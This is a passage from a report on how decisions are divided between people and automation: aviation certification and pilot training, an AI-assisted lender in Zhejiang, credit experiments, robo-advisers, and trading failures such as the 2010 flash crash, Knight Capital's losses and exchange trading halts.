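Certification makes it hard for the division of decisions between crew and automation to change unnoticed. Before approving an airliner, regulators examine whether the proposed crew can control the flight path, avoid collisions, navigate, communicate, monitor the systems and make decisions without being overloaded. Approval for a single pilot to fly a small jet also depends on the equipment. The HondaJet, for example, needs a working autopilot for single-pilot flights, as the companion report by Rutten and colleagues explains. A hospital needs no one's approval to double the number of orders its doctors must confirm, but an airline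 can't fly without a required co-pilot, even on a busy day.

Certification protects passengers only if regulators understand what they are approving. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at one time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but did not update its safety assumptions about pilots to match.

The aviation industry also learns from errors that did not cause an accident. Since 1976 American pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the FAA generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. This gives investigators information about near misses that people might otherwise hide. Learning from errors this way depends on what the reports include. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew on the same aircraft had the same fault, switched off the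 stabiliser motor and landed safely. Their written report mentioned the faulty readings but left out the false stall warning and the fact that they had switched off the motor, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, typically every six months. A pilot who might never see an engine fire in her career can practise handling one twice in an afternoon, with an instructor to point out her mistakes. Doctors who review software have no equivalent unless their hospital plants errors in their work. The Air France crash showed that the training has to cover the right emergencies. Since 2019 American airlines have had to use simulators to train their pilots to recover from full stalls. Simulators don't replace all practice in flight, and in 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions.

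Passengers can't individually choose how decisions are divided between pilots and automation, so airlines don't have to maintain a human service for a shrinking group of customers. A rule that applies to every airline also prevents one from undercutting the others by dropping a pilot. Passengers can easily share the cost, too. If a second pilot costs $300 an hour and the aircraft carries 150 passengers, each pays $2 an hour for that pilot. A patient whose doctor spends ten minutes checking a prescription has to pay for all ten minutes, directly or through an insurer.

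## Finance

Lenders can divide decisions between humans and AI without the kind of certification that regulators require for an airliner's crew. Financial firms can therefore change the division quickly, and some have later reversed the change.

### A lender that brought people back

A small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang has tried three ways of deciding on loan applications. From 2016 to 2020, loan officers assessed every applicant. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI alone decided every application. Since then, the AI has made recommendations and newly hired loan officers have had the final say. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes these changes and uses the company's records to estimate what the officers contribute.

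The company brought people back largely because Chinese regulators had capped interest rates. A lender can accept risky borrowers if it charges them enough to cover the expected losses. Under the cap, the AI could no longer set rates that high, and it rejected so many applicants that the business could not grow as planned.

An invented example shows why people might help. Suppose a lender pays 4% a year for its own money and loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults. If it charges 24%, it profits from a group of borrowers as long as fewer than about 16% of them default. If the law caps the rate at 15%, that limit falls to just under 10%, so the model has to refuse everyone with a predicted default risk of 12%. But half of those applicants might have a risk of 6% and the other half 18%. An officer who can tell them apart can lend to the safer half at 15% and still profit.

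In a later presentation of the study, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say the company also wanted to reach more clients for whom soft information might matter.

The AI now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer and the employee who handled the application then meet the applicant online, usually for about half an hour. The officer can change any of the terms, and often does. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers lent 162,000 yuan at 14.5% interest for 25 months, whereas the AI had recommended 127,000 yuan at 18.2% for 17 months.

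### When the officers helped

Chen and colleagues compared the profit on 18,490 of these loans with the profit they estimated the company would have made on the AI's terms. In their December 2025 draft, they estimated that the officers had reduced profit by an average of 0.5% of the amount lent, although the officers had increased it on 52% of the loans. A small number of very costly decisions pulled the average down. By May 2026, their estimate for the same loans was an average gain of 0.2%, with higher profit on 57% of them.

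The result changed because the researchers changed an assumption about the loans the AI recommended refusing. In the draft, they assumed that the company would otherwise have charged these borrowers the AI's recommended rate, which was often so high that they might have declined the loan. In the revision, they assumed that the company would have charged the average rate on the previous month's loans. This lowered the estimated profit from following the AI from 13,377 to 12,109 yuan per loan, below the 13,153 yuan for the officers' decisions. The new assumption is more realistic, but because changing one assumption reversed the result, the comparison is weak evidence that the officers either helped or harmed the company overall.

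The officers' effect varied with the circumstances, as the revised figures show.

| Circumstance | Difference in the officers' effect on profit, in percentage points of the amount lent |
|---|---|
| Officer recorded that the borrower's family would help | +0.46 |
| Officer recorded an explanation for a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| An existing client or an acquaintance had referred the borrower | +0.22 |
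| Officer decided during the busiest hours of the day | −0.23 |
| Officer decided around a national holiday | −0.39 |
| Officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | −1.00 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

The gains came from soft information. For example, one officer noted that a borrower with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff, the kind of fact that would help the baker. The losses had several causes. Officers may have been lenient with people from their hometown. They also had targets to meet, and the company displayed everyone's approvals on a large screen as they happened. Tiredness probably explains the poorer decisions at busy times.

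The largest loss occurred when borrowers also owed money elsewhere. Chen and colleagues gave two explanations for this, both of which fit the data. They first attributed it to complexity, since an officer has to work out how several debts affect each other. They later presented it as a sign of algorithm aversion, with officers overruling the AI on the cases it handles best.

In July 2024 the company began to base half of each officer's evaluation on how many of their loans had defaulted. It had previously paid more attention to how many they approved. After the change, the loss linked to a shared hometown fell from 1.57 points to 0.31, but the loss during the busiest hours rose from almost nothing to 0.60. The officers may have resisted favouritism more and tired themselves by taking more care. Other things could also have changed between the two halves of the year.

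A manager could not use the table to identify individual bad overrides. Even combined with the month, the borrower's industry and the officer's identity, its strongest factor accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the officers' effect on profit.

### What the lender's records leave out

Nobody can observe who would have defaulted on the AI's terms, so Chen and colleagues assumed that the same borrowers would have. Miao Liu (2026), in a conference discussion also titled *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, calls this the most troubling assumption. Suppose the AI recommends a loan of 100,000 yuan, an officer lends 200,000, and the borrower defaults because the debt is too large. The calculation treats her as if she would have defaulted on the smaller loan too, and so attributes only half of the loss to the officer. The assumption could also favor the AI, because its higher rates and shorter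 terms might have pushed some borrowers into default.

The study also includes only loans that the officers approved, so it leaves out the money they saved by rejecting bad borrowers whom the AI would have accepted and the profit they lost by rejecting good ones. This can make soft information look more useful than it is, because the data include applicants whose stories convinced an officer but not those whose stories didn't. Liu suggests that the company count the AI-approved applications that officers refused. He thinks the gap would matter little if they made up less than 5%, but a good deal if they made up 20–30%.

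Loan officers in Zhejiang disagreed with the AI without being encouraged to, but officers at other companies may defer to it too readily. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when urged to question an AI's recommendations.

### Trade credit and car loans

Two randomised experiments give firmer evidence about when human discretion helps, and their results point in opposite directions.

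In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 companies that let business customers pay for goods after delivery. These suppliers averaged more than 7,000 customers each, so they relied on Credit2B, a firm whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. In November 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers an on-screen slider to raise or lower each limit based on what they knew about the customer.

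Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider. The improvement came from private companies without social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones that used social media. Costello and colleagues infer that credit models can now use public information that once gave human lenders an advantage. A person's advantage from soft information may therefore shrink as more of it becomes data.

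Suppliers with the slider had worse payment results from customers that several suppliers were competing for. Their total orders also grew more, so they may have knowingly accepted some risk to win sales, whereas the model predicted only whether customers would pay. This finding is less certain than the one about obscure companies, because in the abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) report stronger effects in competitive markets but do not mention worse payment there.

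Suppliers without the slider could often depart from the recommended limit too, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Two months is also a short time for judging credit decisions. Costello was on Credit2B's advisory board.

In the other experiment, which began in 2013, a large American car lender sent each application at random either to a human underwriter or to a system that decided alone. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) report in *Rise of the Machines* that about two million applications led to 140,000 loans. The system's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans, and borrowers were 6.8% less likely to default on them.

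According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse as loans became riskier and more complex. This lender would have lost money by automating the easy cases and sending the hard ones to people, as many organisations do.

Incentives probably explain part of the difference. Car dealers can send an application to several lenders, so underwriters have a reason to offer generous terms to win the business. The lender restricted loans to risky borrowers above 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters approved many risky borrowers just below that limit and charged them less than the machine did. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the limit was 8 percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for the underwriters'.

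*When Models Fail*, a working paper by Khoei (2025), examines American car loans made before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. It compares borrowers whose credit scores were just above or below the cutoffs at which lenders relied more on automation. Before the pandemic, loans to the two groups performed about equally well. Once it began, automatically approved loans defaulted more often than those approved by people. Human underwriters had reduced loan amounts and shortened repayment periods, while the models still relied on data from normal times.

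Lenders that used both models and human underwriters shifted only a few applications to people during the pandemic, because their underwriters had little spare time and hiring more was slow. The Zhejiang lender could recruit new officers because its problem developed gradually. A lender that has dismissed its underwriters will find it much harder to replace them in the month its model stops working.

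### Investment advice without an adviser

A *robo-adviser* is an online service that chooses and manages a client's investments automatically. The client answers questions about her income, her goals and how much risk she can accept. The software then assigns her a mix of low-cost funds, with more bonds if she is cautious and more shares if she isn't. WTOP News' *Robo Advisor vs. Online Financial Advisor* (2026) explains that many services restore the original mix at set intervals, usually every quarter. If shares double in value while bonds stay the same, a portfolio that began with 60% in shares will have 75%, and the software will sell some of them.

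Early robo-advisers, such as Betterment in the United States and Nutmeg in Britain, expected clients to manage without a personal adviser. Euromoney's *Private banking* reports that the companies were surprised that their customers also wanted contact with people. Betterment responded with a service that charged 0.40% of a client's investments a year for unlimited access to a qualified financial planner. It also sold single packages of advice for $399, for example to newly married couples who wanted to combine their finances. InvestmentNews' *A human touch in a digital world* (2018) reports that hundreds of planners were working alongside robo-advisers by 2018.

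Betterment's fully automated service cost 0.25% of assets a year at the time, so a client with $100,000 paid $150 a year more for access to a planner. If an hour of the planner's time cost the company $100, the extra fee would cover an hour and a half. The company could offer "unlimited" advice at that price only if most clients seldom asked for it, so clients were, in effect, paying for the assurance that they could reach someone.

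The planners mostly talked to clients about retirement or marriage, while the software kept choosing and rebalancing the funds. This divides the work by stage, with a person helping the client decide what the money is for. A planner's involvement may also make clients more willing to follow the software's plan, as the savings-bank customers were when they knew a banker had been involved.

### Why many robo-advisers closed

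Many services closed before they could find out whether adding people would help. The table shows what happened to some of them.

| Service | What happened | What clients were left with |
|---|---|---|
| Investec Click & Invest (Britain) | Closed in 2019, two years after its launch | Cash or a transfer to another provider |
| JPMorgan Automated Investing (US) | Announced in 2023 that it would close | An account they managed themselves |
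| Goldman Sachs's Marcus Invest (US) | Closed in 2024 | A transfer to Betterment |
| Ellevest's automated service (US) | Closed later | A transfer to Betterment |

The companies mostly blamed weak demand or low profits. Investec said the market was growing much more slowly than it had expected (Greaves, 2019, *Digital wealth manager Investec Click & Invest shuts down*). *Robo-advice momentum has stalled* (Salway, 2020) reports that British firms spent £200 to £500 to attract each client, whose portfolio was typically worth £20,000 to £40,000. At an annual fee of 0.75%, a £30,000 portfolio would bring in £225, so a firm might need two years of fees to recover its advertising spending alone. Nutmeg lost £18.5 million in 2018.

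Automation made each additional client cheap to serve but did not remove the fixed costs. An automated service can therefore shrink until its remaining clients no longer cover its costs and then close, like the human service in the earlier example. Betterment survived partly by taking over its competitors' clients. By the time it acquired Ellevest's accounts, it managed more than $55 billion for over 900,000 customers, according to InvestmentNews' *Ellevest exits robo-advice business, transfers assets to Betterment*. That is about $61,000 per customer, which would bring in roughly $150 a year at a 0.25% annual fee.

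American Banker's *JPMorgan shuttering robo-advisor citing low profits* (2023) reports that the bank planned to leave clients' investments in place when it closed the service and convert their accounts to self-managed ones. Clients who had paid to avoid investment decisions would have to start making them, because nobody would rebalance their portfolios if they did nothing.

Fees also understate what some clients paid. Charles Schwab advertised a robo-adviser with no advisory fee, but the service kept part of every portfolio in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a profit. In 2022 Schwab agreed to pay $187 million after the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused it of misleading clients about this. Suppose a client had $50,000 with the service, including $5,000 in cash. If the cash earned 4 percentage points less than her other investments, she would lose $200 a year, more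 than the $125 that a competitor with a 0.25% fee would have charged.

Whether clients do better with automated advice depends on how they invested before. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied an Indian brokerage's automated tool in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*. Clients who had held only a few shares diversified more and took less risk after adopting it. Those who were already diversified gained little, although they traded more. Clients chose whether to use the tool, so the study cannot fully separate the tool's effects from their reasons for adopting it.

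Firms with many human advisers have approached the same arrangement by adding software. Vanguard introduced a service in 2015 that combined software with human planners for 0.30% a year. Edward Jones, an American firm known for its local branches, followed much later. *Why Edward Jones is finally chasing next-gen investors with a hybrid robo* (Shaw, 2026) describes an automated service built around the firm's existing advisers. Such firms already have clients and staff, so they avoid much of the expense that defeated the newcomers.

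The combination of people and software may not be stable. HSBC may cut close to 70% of its financial advisers in Britain, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by the newsletter continentalwire in *HSBC Is Testing How Few Humans Wealth Management Really Needs*. HSBC has confirmed that it is consulting staff, but it has not confirmed the figure or said that AI is the reason. HSBC's own survey found that investors wanted a human checkpoint, and cuts on that scale would leave far fewer people to provide one.

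### From making trades to setting limits

In trading, people handed almost all individual decisions to computers. Floor traders once agreed the price of each sale with another person. By 2010, computers did most of the trading in American shares, and the fastest could react in a small fraction of the time a person needs to read a number.

People still decide which strategy a trading program follows and set its limits, such as how many shares it may hold, the worst price it may accept and how much it may lose before it stops. They then watch the results and can switch the program off. This resembles bounded delegated action in medicine, where software changes a dose within limits set in advance. However, a trading program can ruin its owner within an hour, while a doctor may have days to correct a wrong dose.

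### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 5% within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint report on the crash that September.

Prices had already been falling that day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2.32 p.m. an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on an index of large American companies. The fund had set the program to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the fund had needed more than five hours for an earlier sale of similar size, in which people made some of the trades and took the price into account.

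Trading volume was a poor measure of how much selling the market could absorb. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. If such trading raises the volume from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, a program set to sell 9% of the volume will sell 9,000 a minute instead of 4,500, even though no new long-term buyers have appeared.

At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. Five seconds was too short for anyone to investigate, so the pause probably helped by letting buy orders build up.

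The people who intervened made matters worse for some shares. Many firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved too far, and their staff had to decide whether to restart them. They could not tell whether the prices were real or the result of faulty data, and some firms withdrew from the market. Withdrawing was a sensible way to protect each firm, but it left very few buyers. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, which had been trading at around $40, briefly sold for one cent.

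The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, but only those at least 60% above or below the shares' recent price, so an investor whose shares had sold for half their earlier price got nothing back.

The cause remains in dispute. The futures exchange objected that the fund's sales were only a small part of the trading. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the market that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year.

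### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC explained how in a 2013 order.

When Knight was installing new software on eight servers, a technician forgot one. That server still contained an old function, unused for years, that sent out orders without registering that they had already been filled. The new software used a signal that had once activated this function. When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and activated the old function. It made more than four million trades, about 1,500 per second, in the shares of 154 companies before Knight stopped it.

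Staff had a chance to prevent this because Knight's systems sent them 97 automatic emails mentioning the fault before the market opened. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them as they arrived.

Once trading began, people at the firm could see that something was wrong but did not know what. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. A competent engineer might have reasoned the same way on an ordinary day, but the firm was losing about $10 million a minute and had no written procedure for when to disconnect the system from the market.

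Knight had set a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated. The limit could have contained the loss, but it was not connected to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions worth several billion dollars. Outside investors rescued the firm within days, and a competitor acquired it the next year.

A person at Knight could have decided in advance how much the firm was willing to lose, and worked out afterwards which server was at fault, but nobody could review 1,500 trades a second. Even if an employee had noticed the problem, understood it and pressed a stop button within a minute, the firm would have lost roughly $10 million.

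### Automatic halts

Regulators have responded to such failures by requiring brokers to automate part of the decision to stop trades. An American rule adopted in November 2010 requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders if they exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, and it paid $12 million.

Exchanges themselves also halt trading. They had introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987, but the flash crash did not trigger them. Within weeks of it, they began pausing trading in individual shares whose prices moved too sharply. A more precise system replaced these pauses from 2013. For most of the trading day, it blocks trades in most large companies' shares at prices more than 5% above or below the average of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that range for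 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The market-wide halts now depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is almost the end of the day |
| 13% | The same |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The exchange's computers apply these rules whether or not the fall is justified. This has an advantage over leaving each firm to decide, because everybody stops together and no firm loses business by withdrawing first. During a long halt, people can look for news, check their systems and cancel orders. The 7% halt stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Prices were falling for a real reason, so the halts could give investors time to think but could not be expected to reverse the fall.

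Halts can also cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Some funds sold for far less than the shares they owned were worth, partly because traders could not value a fund while some of the shares it owned were not trading. People had to notice that the rule for restarting trading after a pause was working badly and rewrite it. That took months, and investors who had sold that morning had already taken the loss.
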